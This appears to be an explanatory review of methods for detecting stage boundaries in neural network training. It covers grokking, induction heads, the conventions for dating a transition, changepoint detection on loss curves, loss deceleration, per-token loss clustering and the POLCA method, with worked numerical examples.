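# Detecting stage boundaries in neural network training from trajectories and checkpoints

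## What is a stage boundary, and what is there to find it with?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them in steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of data, measures how wrong the predictions are, and changes every weight a little in a direction that should reduce the error. The learning rate sets the size of the change. Large runs usually raise the learning rate at the start, which is called warm-up, and then lower it slowly. An epoch is one pass through the training data. In some small experiments, every batch contains the whole training set, so an epoch is a single step.

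The loss measures a model's error. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, measured in nats. A per-example loss is the loss on one token or one data point. The total loss is the average over all the data evaluated, and practitioners watch its curve during a run. Training programs also save occasional copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The training trajectory is the sequence of weights, or of quantities measured from them.

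Total loss mostly falls smoothly, but networks learn some things at an uneven pace. A transition is a period in which some property of the model changes much faster than before and after. Transitions divide a run into stages, and a stage boundary is the step at which an analyst places the division. A transition need not be discontinuous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, uses "phase transition" about as loosely, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or representations that may well be gradual.

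The usual way to find a transition is to pick a skill, build a test for it (a probe) and run the probe on every checkpoint. This finds only transitions in skills that somebody thought to test. Skill-agnostic methods don't need a prior description of what the model is learning, so they may catch transitions that probes miss. Researchers can then use the dates of those transitions to choose which checkpoints to look inside.

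### Grokking and induction heads

Grokking is generalisation to unseen data that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p. The network trains on some of the p² possible sums, and the rest test whether it has learned the rule or only memorised answers. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. In their most dramatic case, division modulo 97 with half the table for training, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half took close to a million steps to reach that level. Later work relies most on a run from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a small transformer (the standard architecture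 of language models) on 30% of the sums modulo 113, with strong weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. They then worked out the algorithm it had learned, which turns addition into rotation around a circle, and traced its development through training. The network memorised until about epoch 1,400, built the general algorithm until 9,400, and shed the memorised solution until 14,000. Test loss dropped only in the last of these periods, although the algorithm had been growing for some 8,000 epochs. The delay also depends on how much of the table is used for training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the table modulo 97 and reports that the delay disappears with larger fractions.

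An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern seen earlier. If B followed A before, and A has just appeared again, it raises the probability of B. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models got better at using long contexts. Loss was lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, and this gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. The total loss also showed a small bump. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.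 A smaller and more controlled experiment, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), reduces a model to 19 quantities and finds that three of them, which together make up an induction head, drive the drop in loss.

Both cases make good testbeds, meaning training setups in which the timing of a transition is known independently of the method under test. However, Olsson and colleagues chose their window from the slope of the long-context score, and a different rule would have given a somewhat different window.

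### One event, several dates

Take a loss with a single clean drop and no noise:

L(t) = 2 + 1 / (1 + exp((t − 5000) / 500))

The loss falls from 3 to 2, and s is the fraction of the drop still to come. The slope is −s(1 − s)/500, which is steepest at step 5,000, where s = 1/2 and the loss falls by 0.0005 per step. The curve bends most sharply where 6s² − 6s + 1 = 0, at s ≈ 0.79 and s ≈ 0.21, which is 500 × ln(2 + √3), or about 660 steps, on either side of the middle. Locating the plateaus requires a threshold for flatness. If a plateau is wherever the slope's magnitude is under 5% of its maximum, the first one ends near step 2,820 and the second begins near step 7,180.

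| Convention | Rule | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau before | slope rises above 5% of its maximum | 2,820 |
| Onset | largest downward acceleration | 4,340 |
| Midpoint | steepest slope | 5,000 |
| Levelling-off | largest deceleration | 5,660 |
| Plateau after | slope sinks below 5% of its maximum | 7,180 |

Two methods can therefore differ by a thousand steps or more and still have found the same event.

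Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, date by onset. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, and looked for the sharpest angle in a metric f, using measurements a distance Δ to either side:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

In their runs, the loss drops steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The formula finds two onsets associated with that drop. The earlier is a break in how closely the attention heads follow grammatical relations, and the later is a break in the model's scores on a grammar test. So the date of a boundary depends on the metric as well as the convention.

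The formula picks out the onset when a metric rises, as accuracy does, but when a loss falls it picks out the point where the drop flattens out, because that is where the slope increases most. In the example above, it gives 5,660, and flipping the sign of the loss gives the onset, 4,340. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) applies the formula to losses and describes the result as the start of a breakthrough, but as printed, the formula would mark the end of a simple drop. The result also depends on the width Δ. With the sign flipped, Δ = 1,000 puts the onset in the example at about 4,170, and Δ = 2,000 puts it at about 3,770. Wider windows give earlier onsets, but they are often unavoidable when checkpoints are far apart.

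Midpoints are steadier. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit the same kind of S-shaped curve to training accuracy and to validation accuracy, and date each jump at half its height. The fit uses all the measurements, so one noisy checkpoint has little effect on the date, and a poor fit is a sign that the jump does not have the assumed shape. Their curve is symmetric, so it is steepest at half height, but a drop that begins sharply and tails off slowly would be steepest well before it was halfway down.

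Much of the grokking literature uses an accuracy threshold instead, and the thresholds vary. Power and colleagues count the steps until validation accuracy first reaches 99%. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) measures the gap between coming within 5% of the best training accuracy and coming within 5% of the best test accuracy, while *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the delay as a ratio of the two times. In the worked example, a threshold of 99% of the drop puts the boundary at step 7,300, later than any in the table. Accuracy can also fall back below a threshold after crossing it. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), it dips under 95% long after grokking, so labeling each moment by its current accuracy would place those late moments "before the transition". Using the first crossing instead changed the labels of 47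 logged moments.

The plateau convention puts boundaries on either side of a change, which makes the transition a stage of its own. The midpoint convention instead cuts the example into two stages at step 5,000, when the model is changing fastest. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses plateaus, placing boundaries at flat points in a geometric measure (the local learning coefficient) plotted against the logarithm of time. In the paper's two-layer language model, the induction circuit takes up two stages, with the helper heads forming from step 6,500 to 8,500 and the induction heads from then until step 17,000.

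This convention needs another threshold, for how small a slope counts as flat. In the example, tightening it from 5% of the maximum slope to 1% moves the marks out to about 2,010 and 7,990, which makes the stage more than a third longer even though the curve hasn't changed. The choice of threshold also affects real measurements. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) detects a phase when an agent's behaviour comes within a set distance of known reference behaviours. Lowering that distance from 0.15 to 0.085 lengthened the typical interval between two of the phases by 43%, counted in checkpoints. Boundaries are therefore hard to compare unless papers report the convention and threshold used for each one.

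### What a run leaves behind

Often an analyst has only the log of total loss. It takes no extra work to collect and is usually recorded at short intervals, so the analyst can search it for bends and bumps. But Hu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, point out that a language model's loss goes up on a batch of gibberish and also when the model develops in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. An analyst can't tell the two apart from the curve alone. Kangaslahti and colleagues stress that many S-shaped drops at different times can add up to a smooth decline, so a smooth curve is not good evidence that nothing happened.

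Per-example losses partly solve this problem. Someone has to log them during training or compute them afterwards by running the checkpoints over a fixed set of data. Olsson and colleagues used 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. An analyst can then group the examples that improve together and see which ones get worse, a change that cancels out in the average. But per-example losses give little information about which part of the network changed.

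Saved weights are the most useful thing to have, because an analyst who also has the data can recompute almost everything else from them, including losses on any example, the size of the weights, how far they moved between checkpoints, the curvature of the loss nearby, and any probe invented later. But if a transition begins and ends between two checkpoints, the analyst can see only that the checkpoints differ, not when in the gap the transition happened. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time for their large models, and they count this against their own evidence because two changes coincide more easily when the points are far apart.

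For small models there is a way around the problem. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* first logs a few numbers every 100 steps and saves no weights. After identifying the interesting steps, it repeats each run from the same random seed and saves the weights only at those steps, stopping if the loss, the weight norm or a digital fingerprint of the model differs from the first pass. This requires exactly repeatable training and enough money to train twice, and few large runs are likely to meet both conditions.

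Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes while it processes an input. Anyone with checkpoints and inputs can compute them, and a developer could also share recorded activations while keeping the weights private. Researchers can use them to compare how the model represents the same inputs at different points in training, and to tie a change to a particular component. Olsson and colleagues ran models on repeated sequences of random tokens and scored every attention head by how strongly it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The scores of particular heads rose during the window.

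An analyst can test whether a boundary recurs by comparing runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes things like the initial weights and the order of the data. Chen and colleagues show three seeds of BERT, and in each the grammatical attention pattern emerges almost entirely within one brief window. This makes it unlikely that the boundary is an accident of a single run, but it doesn't rule out a cause that all the runs share. If the learning rate falls at step 10,000 in every run, any resulting kink in the loss will recur across seeds. Such a boundary is spurious, because it comes from the training setup or the measurement rather than from a change in what the model has learned. Olsson and colleagues checked for this, and their window did not appear to line up with any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay.

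## Can boundaries be read off the total loss curve?

A changepoint is a time at which the mean, slope, variance or another statistical property of a series changes. Statisticians have studied how to find changepoints since the 1950s, at first for industrial quality control, and their methods can be applied to any series of numbers, including the total loss recorded during training. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) breaks these methods into three parts that an analyst can choose separately: a cost function for each segment, a penalty for each boundary, and a search method.

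### Costs, penalties and searches

The cost measures how badly a simple description fits a segment. Often the description is the segment's mean, and the cost is the sum of the readings' squared distances from it. For example, the readings 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 have a mean of 4 when treated as one segment. Each reading is 1 away from the mean, so the cost is 6. With a cut after the third reading, every reading equals its segment's mean, so the total cost is 0.

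Cost alone can't settle the number of boundaries, because an extra cut never raises it. The analyst therefore adds a penalty β for each boundary and looks for the segmentation with the lowest score:

score = (sum of the segment costs) + β × (number of boundaries)

In the example, one segment scores 6 and two segments score β, so any penalty β below 6 gives the right split. Further cuts only raise the score.

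Most analysts set β by a formula. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter in the model, and the penalty grows with the logarithm of n, the number of readings. For changes in mean under noise of variance σ², it gives β = 2σ² ln n if the boundary's position counts as a parameter along with the new mean, and σ² ln n if only the new mean counts. Both versions are in use. With six readings and σ = 1, the larger β is 3.6, so a drop in the loss is detected if placing a boundary there reduces the squared error by 6. At σ = 1.3, β exceeds 6 and the same drop is missed. Analysts usually have to estimate σ from the data too. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), on changepoints in short ecological records, estimates it from the differences between neighbouring readings, which slow movements in the series hardly affect.

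The search is hard because n readings allow 2^(n−1) segmentations. Binary segmentation finds the single cut that most improves the fit, keeps it if the improvement exceeds β, and repeats on each part. This is quick, but it places the first cut while the data still contain other changes, and it never revises that cut.

PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, is guaranteed to find the lowest score. It moves through the series from the left and stores F(s), the best score for the first s readings:

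F(s) = the minimum over t < s of [F(t) + cost of readings t + 1 to s + β], with F(0) = −β

Here t is the position of the last boundary before s. With β = 2, the example gives F = 0 for each of the first three readings. At the fourth, leaving the series whole scores 3 and cutting after the third reading scores 2, so F(4) = 2. PELT saves time by dropping any t for which F(t) plus the cost of readings t + 1 to s is at least F(s), because a last boundary at s will then always do at least as well. In the example, PELT drops the no-boundary option when it reaches the fifth reading.

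Under mild conditions, the running time grows in proportion to n. One of these conditions is that longer series contain more changepoints. Killick and colleagues note that this need not hold when a fixed period is sampled more often. Logging a training run more densely is an example of such sampling. In the worst case, the running time grows with n².

### CUSUM and online detection

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is an older test for a single change. The analyst subtracts the overall mean from each reading and keeps a running total of the differences. For 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 the total runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and its peak marks the boundary. The peak must also exceed a threshold, which serves the same purpose as the penalty. For a cut after reading t, the squared total multiplied by n/(t(n − t)) equals the saving in squared-error cost. In this example the saving is 9 × 6/9 = 6, as before. *How Large Language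 Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses CUSUM on grammar scores instead of losses.

All of this assumes that the training run is over. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that works while readings are still arriving. It tracks the run length, which is the number of readings since the last changepoint. At each new reading the run length either grows by one or falls to zero, so the method keeps a probability for every possible run length. To update them, it multiplies each probability by how well the readings in that run predicted the new one. It then moves a fixed share λ, the prior chance of a change at any step, to run length zero, moves the rest up by one, and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. A reading of 3 after a long run of 5s would shift probability towards short runs, and a second and third 3 would shift more. The output is a distribution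 over possible dates for the last changepoint, which is more informative than a single step, but it depends on λ and on the assumed model of a segment.

### The trend has to be in the model

A loss curve keeps falling between transitions, so its segments don't have constant means. The steady decline 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 has a total squared error of 17.5 as one segment and 4 when cut in the middle. This reduction of 13.5 is more than twice the reduction from the real step in the first series, so any penalty β low enough to detect the step also puts a false boundary in the decline. CUSUM has the same problem, with a peak of 4.5 for the decline and 3 for the step. More data makes the problem worse. If a curve falls evenly by D over n readings, the first false cut reduces the squared error by about nD²/16, while the penalty grows only with ln n.

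Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, encountered this problem with 362 years of temperatures from central England. Fitting flat segments gave seven changepoints, the last few of which were successive steps up the warming trend. Fitting segments with a trend gave three changepoints when both the level and the slope could jump at a boundary, but only one when the slope had to stay the same or the segments had to meet. They then simulated 500 series with a gentle trend, and BIC selected the correct model, the one with a trend, in only 18% of them. A steep trend is easier to recognise, so false boundaries in loss curves are probably most likely late in training, when the loss is falling slowly.

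Fitting a line to each segment, instead of a constant, avoids false boundaries in a steady decline, because one line already fits the decline exactly and a cut can't reduce the error. But it also makes real steps harder to detect. For the losses 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3, cutting at the step reduces the total squared error by 6 with constant fits but by only about 1.4 with line fits, because a single sloping line already follows much of the drop.

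Straight lines should be fitted to a loss curve on logarithmic axes. If the loss falls as a power of the step, L = b × t^(−c), then ln L = ln b − c × ln t, which is a straight line, and a boundary is a kink where the slope changes. Taking differences between readings turns the change of slope into a change of mean, which PELT can detect, but it makes the kink harder to locate precisely. *Localising change points in piecewise polynomials of general degrees* (2020) shows that the smallest achievable error in locating a kink among n readings grows as n^(2/3) with the original series, but as n² with the differenced one. Subtracting one fitted line before running PELT, as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does for its own measurements, avoids this loss of precision, but any curvature that the line misses stays in the data.

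Fearnhead and Grose (2022) describe *cpop*, software that fits joined line segments directly. Standard PELT can't do this because segments that must meet aren't independent. Binary segmentation also fails because it tends to put a kink in the middle of the stretch between two real ones. The software allows uneven spacing and uneven noise. Loss curves need both, because later steps bunch together on a log axis and the noise rarely stays the same size throughout a run. In one of their simulations, assuming equal noise produced two false changepoints where the noise was larger than assumed. In another, with three true changes and noise prone to extreme values, the software reported 11 changes until they required at least 10 readings between changes. Loss spikes could plausibly produce false changepoints in the same way.

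### Correlated noise

The standard penalties also assume that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the last, which is often untrue of a training log. Each new batch brings fresh noise, but the weights also fluctuate, and one fluctuation can raise the loss for many steps. Smoothing adds more correlation. In a 100-step moving average of independent readings, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.99.

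When noise is autocorrelated, a run of high readings can look like a new level. *Generalised mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time series data* (2024) summarises earlier work as showing that autocorrelation generally inflates false positives in methods that don't allow for it. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) adds that such methods may also find too few changes. In *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020), Romano, Rigaill and colleagues give the example of measurements from a probe lowered down a borehole, where the signal should jump between layers of rock. A method with default settings reported far too many jumps.

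Suppose the noise in each reading is φ times the previous reading's noise plus an independent term. The variance of a long segment's mean is then (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be with independent noise, which is three times as large at φ = 0.5. Estimating σ² from the differences between neighbouring readings adds to the error, because correlated neighbours differ less. At φ = 0.5, the estimate is half the true value. Together, these two effects make the penalty about six times too low.

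Raising the penalty is the simplest correction, and may be enough when the correlation is mild. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) finds that ordinary CUSUM then loses little power if the threshold allows for the correlation. In the borehole data, however, Romano and colleagues still got too many changes with a higher penalty. They got a sensible result by modelling the noise and letting the mean drift between jumps. But *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) shows that assuming correlation where there is none reduces a test's power to detect real changes, and assuming more correlation reduces it further. If the correlation dies away very slowly, noise becomes hard to distinguish from a change. According to *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* (2006), many changepoint tests report a change in such series when there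 is none.

An analyst who doesn't trust any noise model can vary the penalty instead. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) gives an efficient way to find the best segmentation for each penalty in a range. Fearnhead and Grose plot the remaining misfit against the number of boundaries and look for an elbow, after which more boundaries reduce the misfit only slightly. In a simulation with correlated noise and 10 changes, the elbow was at 10. A boundary that appears only in a narrow range of penalties deserves little confidence.

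### Loss deceleration

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found a boundary in the total loss by fitting lines on log-log axes. They trained six language models, with between 14 million and 472 million weights, for about 262,000 steps, and added the loss curves of two larger open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. In all eight, the loss falls steeply at first and then bends into a much shallower line. They call the bend loss deceleration, and describe it with a smoothly broken power law:

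L(t) = b × t^(−c₀) × (1 + (t/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Well before step d, the last factor is close to 1, so the curve is a line with slope −c₀ on log-log axes. Well after d, the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). The two lines cross at d, which marks the boundary, and f sets how gradual the bend is. Before fitting, each batch loss was replaced by the average loss over the latest sixth of the run so far. Because this average includes no later losses, the fit probably places the bend a little late, perhaps by a few hundred steps.

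| Model | Step of break | Loss at break | Rate after break (c₀ + c₁) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 37M | 5,900 | 3.60 | 0.016 | 3.40 |
| 78M | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 285M | 5,300 | 3.14 | 0.025 | 2.87 |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

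At a rate of 0.013, doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by 0.9%, and at 0.053 by 3.6%. Before the break, each doubling lowered the smallest model's loss by about 11%. Larger models mostly reach the break at a lower loss and improve faster afterwards. There are small exceptions, although Mircea and colleagues call the improvements with size monotonic. For example, the 472M model has a slightly higher loss at the break than the 285M model. The step at which the break occurs follows size less closely. It is nearly the same for the four smallest models, and it is later in OLMo-7B than in OLMo-1B, which Mircea and colleagues attribute to OLMo-7B's warm-up of 5,000 steps instead of 2,000.

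The number of breaks in the formula was fixed at one rather than chosen with a penalty, so the fit can't show that there is only one stage boundary. The fit is close, though, with typical errors of around 1%. The observed bend is also far sharper than a loss floor alone would explain. A loss with a floor, L = a + b × t^(−c), bends on log-log axes without any event in training, and the fit sets the floor a to zero. That curve is a special case of the formula with f = 1/c, so c = 0.2 gives f = 5. The fitted values of f lie between 0.2 and 0.76, and a smaller f means a sharper bend.

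The step at which the break occurs also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In separate runs of a 144M-parameter model on different data, the break came at about step 5,650 with AdamW, which the main experiments used, and at step 1,569 with Muon.

To explain the bend, Mircea and colleagues looked at individual tokens. Writing Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the changes in each token's loss between two checkpoints, they define destructive interference as:

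D = 1 − |Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …| / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + …)

If one token's loss falls by 0.5 and another's rises by 0.4, D is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89, and most of the change cancels out. The size of the change in total loss is exactly M × (1 − D), where M is the average size of the changes on single tokens. During deceleration, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which slows progress by a factor of 1.5, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which slows it by a factor of 10. The losses on single tokens were still changing a good deal, but improvements on some tokens were mostly offset by worse predictions on others, a pattern called zero-sum learning.

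They trace it to the gradients. A token's gradient gives how its loss would change if each weight grew slightly. When two tokens' gradients have opposite signs for the same weight, changing that weight to lower one token's loss raises the other's. This opposition was already high at the start of training and reached its maximum around the time of deceleration. Computing a gradient for every token is slow, so they used a faster approximation, which behaved like the exact measure in models of up to 144M weights. They also checked how well the gradients predict changes in token losses, and after deceleration the predicted and actual changes correlated almost perfectly.

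The accounting in terms of M and D holds because it is an identity. The claim that opposing gradients cause the bend is weaker, because no experiment removed the opposition to see whether the bend disappeared. The timing of the rise in D also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. D rises sooner with a fixed gap of 1,000 steps than in the main results, which compare step t with step 2t.

### What the average can and cannot show

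Deceleration is visible in the total loss because it affects tokens across the whole dataset. Noise can hide a narrower change. For example, if a model learns something that lowers the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens, the total loss falls by only 0.01. Placing a boundary at a step of size δ, with m readings on each side, reduces the squared error by mδ²/2. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.05, this reduction exceeds the BIC penalty of 2σ² ln n only when there are about 730 readings on each side. That calculation assumes independent noise and no trend, so detecting the step in a real log would take more readings.

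A smooth total loss curve can also hide sudden changes in its parts. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that the losses of single tokens drop at different times. A skill can even get worse while the average loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on a task where it must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Accuracy drops below chance early in training and then recovers. Over the same period, the loss on a fixed sample of text falls at every checkpoint measured, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

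Two models with the same total loss can be at different stages. Mircea and colleagues compared OLMo-1B checkpoints from after that model's deceleration with OLMo-7B checkpoints that had the same loss but were from before or during the larger model's deceleration. The smaller model typically did better on downstream tasks.

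## What do the losses on single examples show that the average hides?

Take nine tokens whose losses each fall from 3 to 2 along the S-shaped curve used earlier, with midpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 9,000. Each loss does about three-quarters of its falling within 1,000 steps of its midpoint and barely moves otherwise. The average of the nine falls almost in a straight line:

| Step | Token with midpoint 3,000 | Token with midpoint 5,000 | Token with midpoint 7,000 | Average of all nine |
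|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.88 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| 3,000 | 2.50 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| 4,000 | 2.12 | 2.88 | 3.00 | 2.61 |
| 5,000 | 2.02 | 2.50 | 2.98 | 2.50 |
| 6,000 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.88 | 2.39 |
| 7,000 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| 8,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.17 |

In the middle of the run, the slope of the average loss varies by only about 0.2%, so a changepoint method would have almost nothing to detect. The average is smooth because the drops in loss on single examples overlap in time. If each drop took a fifth as long, the average would fall in visible steps. But real datasets have millions of tokens, whose drops fill the gaps between steps, so a transition is visible in the average only if the losses on many tokens drop together.

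*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* tests this picture on a model with 1.5 billion weights and 300 billion tokens of training data. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to each token's loss, which gives the size of the main drop, its sharpness and its midpoint, or learning time. Many tokens are learned early, and the number learned at later points in training falls roughly as a power law. Giving every token's drop the same average shape, and keeping only the learning times, closely reproduces the slope of the total loss. In the paper's artificial version of the nine-token example, which uses arithmetic problems of ten lengths in equal numbers, the total loss fell nearly in a straight line while the model learned the shortest problems first and the longest last.

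Fitting an S-shaped curve gives a midpoint even when the loss falls gradually, so a learning time alone doesn't show that the loss fell abruptly. Learning times do seem to depend more on the token than on chance. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* shows the loss on the same tokens dropping at about the same times in three runs with different seeds. It also describes the curves in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* as reproducible. For that earlier study, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) followed a million tokens through five runs.

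If learning times are spread as smoothly as these results suggest, the run as a whole may not divide naturally into stages. Boundaries would then exist only for particular groups of tokens, and an analyst would have to find those groups before looking for boundaries.

### Clustering the curves

One way to find them is to cluster the loss curves. Each curve becomes a point with one coordinate per checkpoint, so tokens whose losses move together lie close together. HDBSCAN, a common clustering algorithm, finds regions where the points are dense and marks isolated points as outliers. The analyst has to choose a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. The analyst can then apply any of the dating conventions to a cluster's average curve.

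Clustering tokens by their loss curves works well if each token depends on one skill. But suppose some tokens depend on skill A, which the model learns at step 2,000, some on skill B, which it learns at step 6,000, and some on both. The loss on the last group drops twice, so its curve resembles neither of the others. Ten skills give 45 possible pairs, and many of those pairs will have too few tokens to form a cluster. Conversely, if the model learns two unrelated skills at the same time, their tokens will end up in the same cluster.

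*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) borrows two terms from genetics. A token is monogenic if the model's performance on it depends on a single skill, and polygenic if it depends on several. In the paper's artificial task every example is monogenic, but in natural language the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes, which suggests that most are polygenic. This evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes rather than following one model through training, and the classification assumes that skills come in discrete units.

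Polygenic tokens, whose loss can fall in several drops, are compatible with the good fits in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. A single S-shaped curve captures a token's largest drop and leaves any smaller ones as error, so a polygenic token can still get a reasonable fit and a single date.

### How POLCA splits one token's loss

To separate the skills behind a polygenic token, the analyst has to split its loss into parts. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, loss change allocation, that divides each change in the total loss among the individual weights. For a small step, a weight's share is roughly the slope of the loss with respect to that weight multiplied by the distance the weight moved. If two weights have slopes of 2 and −1 and move by −0.1 and −0.05, their shares are −0.2 and +0.05. The loss falls by 0.15, and it would have fallen further if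 the second weight had stayed still. Lan and colleagues found that some entire layers raised the loss overall, and suggested that oscillation during training may be the reason.

POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), which Kangaslahti and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, changes this by working on single examples, replacing individual weights with directions that can combine all of them, and adding a term for curvature.

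POLCA takes its directions from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. POLCA goes through the checkpoints in order. At each one, it computes the Hessian on a sample of training data, removes the directions already collected, and adds the remaining directions with the sharpest curvature. In the experiments, it adds one direction at a time.

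Kangaslahti and colleagues expect sharply curved directions to be meaningful because gradients vary a lot along them, so each may correspond to a distinction the model is learning to make. But the weights often just oscillate along the sharpest directions, so POLCA discards any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run.

Next, for each example x, direction b and pair of neighbouring checkpoints, POLCA computes

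change in loss = g × m + ½ × λ × m²

Here m is the distance the weights moved along b, and g and λ are the slope and curvature of x's loss along b. If g = −3, m = 0.1 and λ = 4, the first-order term is −0.3 and the second-order term is +0.02, so the movement along b accounts for a change of −0.28 in x's loss.

Computing λ separately for every example would take too long, so POLCA estimates it from the curvature of the total loss, scaled by how much the slope of x's loss changed compared with the slope of the total. This assumes that an example's loss curves along the same directions as the total loss, which the paper says is unlikely to hold exactly. In practice, the paper reports very similar results with and without the second-order term. Its table gives them a cosine similarity of 0.0005, which would mean almost no resemblance, and a distance of 0.99987, so the two labels are presumably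 swapped.

The projected loss of x along b is the sum of these changes from the start of training. It begins at zero and falls whenever movement along b improves the prediction of x. For each direction separately, POLCA removes the tokens whose projected loss rises, then uses HDBSCAN to cluster the projected losses of the rest. A polygenic token can therefore belong to different clusters along different directions.

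### The addition experiment

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on addition, where they could label the skills exactly. They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers, and followed 5,000 output tokens, the four digits of each of 1,250 answers. The two skills are adding the digits in a particular place and adding a 1 carried over from the place to the right.

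The digit places have different loss curves, so clustering the ordinary ("exact") losses largely recovers them. The carry is harder to recover because tokens that need one occur across the digit places. The paper scores each cluster by its homogeneity, the share of its tokens that need a carry, and reports the best cluster for each method. Recall is the share of carry tokens, excluding those HDBSCAN marked as outliers, that end up in that cluster.

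| What HDBSCAN clusters | Best carry homogeneity | Recall of that cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0% |
| LCA, on 50 large weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
| POLCA, Hessians in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 30.4% |
| POLCA, first-order term only | 0.948 | 0.767 | 30.7% |
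| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

With random digits, a carry reaches the tens place 45% of the time and the hundreds place 49.5% of the time. The exact-loss score of 0.514 is therefore barely above what picking tokens from those places at random would score. POLCA's best cluster, by contrast, is almost all carries.

But the comparison favours POLCA, because its score is the best from up to 50 separate clusterings, one for each direction, while exact loss gets a single clustering. POLCA's next two scores were 0.946 and 0.903, so the top one is not a fluke, but random directions also reached 0.902. Most of the improvement over exact loss seems to come from splitting the loss along many mixed directions and keeping the best result, with the Hessian adding less. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task. An analyst without labels couldn't do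 that, and would also have to work out which of the many clusters was the interesting one.

### What counts as a hidden breakthrough

In the last column of the table, the paper counts a breakthrough as hidden if the break dates of a cluster's tokens average later than the point where the average exact loss levels off, at around step 1,000. It finds these dates with a formula that Chen and colleagues used for rising scores. For a falling loss, the formula as printed marks the end of the drop rather than the start. If the code uses the formula as printed, the 35.5% includes any cluster whose drop began before step 1,000 and ended after it. Reversing the sign of the loss would fix this and could lower the figure.

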